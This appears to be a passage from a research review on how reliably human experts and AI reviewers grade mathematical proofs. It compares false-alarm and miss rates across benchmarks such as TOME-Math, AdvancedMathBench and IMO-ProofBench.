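This inference is invalid because one of two claims can be true even if they aren't both true. As far as the premise goes, the song could be classical music from the 18th century that Max listens to. The writer cited De Morgan's law, a real rule of logic, but it only implies that at least one of the two claims is false. In real life, the song is neither classical nor medieval, so the conclusion is easy to believe. Evans and colleagues' students similarly accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions.

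The people who checked these derivations could not have detected the errors from the final answers, because Ansari and Liza kept only problems whose recorded answer follows from the premises. The 21 errors can't be turned into a miss rate, because there is no record of how many errors the checkers found and removed. Passing Z3 also doesn't guarantee that a step is sound. In a sample of 50 steps that passed, four had translations that did not match what the writer had said.

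The TOME-Math audit may contain similar misses in AI proofs. The AI reviewer read each solution eight times and rejected it if any reading found an error. Experts accepted 2.8% of the solutions in which all eight readings found an error, and 68.4% of those in which only one did. Fang and colleagues count every rejected solution that the experts accepted as a mistake by the AI reviewer, because they treat the experts' labels as correct.

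Most of these are probably the AI reviewer's mistakes, especially where it objected in only one reading. But the experts never saw the objections, so they may have overlooked a real error in some of the solutions. If the experts reread the disputed TOME-Math solutions alongside the objections, as McAleese and colleagues' reviewers did with CriticGPT's critiques, they could identify and classify any errors they had missed.

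### Rejecting correct proofs

Graders can also reject a valid proof because they don't recognise the method. Fang et al., Pandit et al. and Ma et al. all told their experts that the reference solution was only one valid approach, but none reports how often experts still rejected a correct proof. In the TOME-Math audit, two experts gave different verdicts on about 19 of the 180 solutions, and the results don't show how many of these disagreements were false alarms. The nearest measure for people is still the PRMBench volunteer's false-alarm rate on correct alternative solutions, which was low.

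Fang and colleagues report that experts accepted 18.1% of the solutions that the AI reviewer had rejected. Together with their other results, this implies a false-alarm rate of about 22% and a miss rate of about 7%. The high false-alarm rate is unsurprising, because the reviewer reads each solution eight times and rejects it if it objects even once.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 of the valid proofs (about 21%) and accepted 112 of the invalid ones (about 27%). In 94 of the wrong rejections, it was too strict about matters such as conventional omissions, equivalent wording or notation. Of the invalid proofs it accepted, 74 contained reasoning errors, a category that combines logical leaps, circular arguments, false claims and miscalculations. Another 25 had structural errors, such as incomplete arguments. These figures treat the experts' labels as correct, so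 if an expert overlooked a real gap and GPT-5.5 objected to it, the objection would count as excessive strictness.

A solution from IMO-ProofBench shows how much a grade can depend on the grading standard. The solution used an approach absent from the reference solution and marking guidelines, and its "Key Lemma" omitted the condition that a certain line segment has a fixed slope. The lemma is false without that condition, though the proof is immediate once it is added. The human grader gave the solution 6 out of 7 because the rest was complete, while the automatic grader marked the whole solution as wrong. Luong and colleagues consider the automatic grader too harsh, but a step grader following the Hard2Verify instructions would also have to fail the lemma and every step that relies on it.
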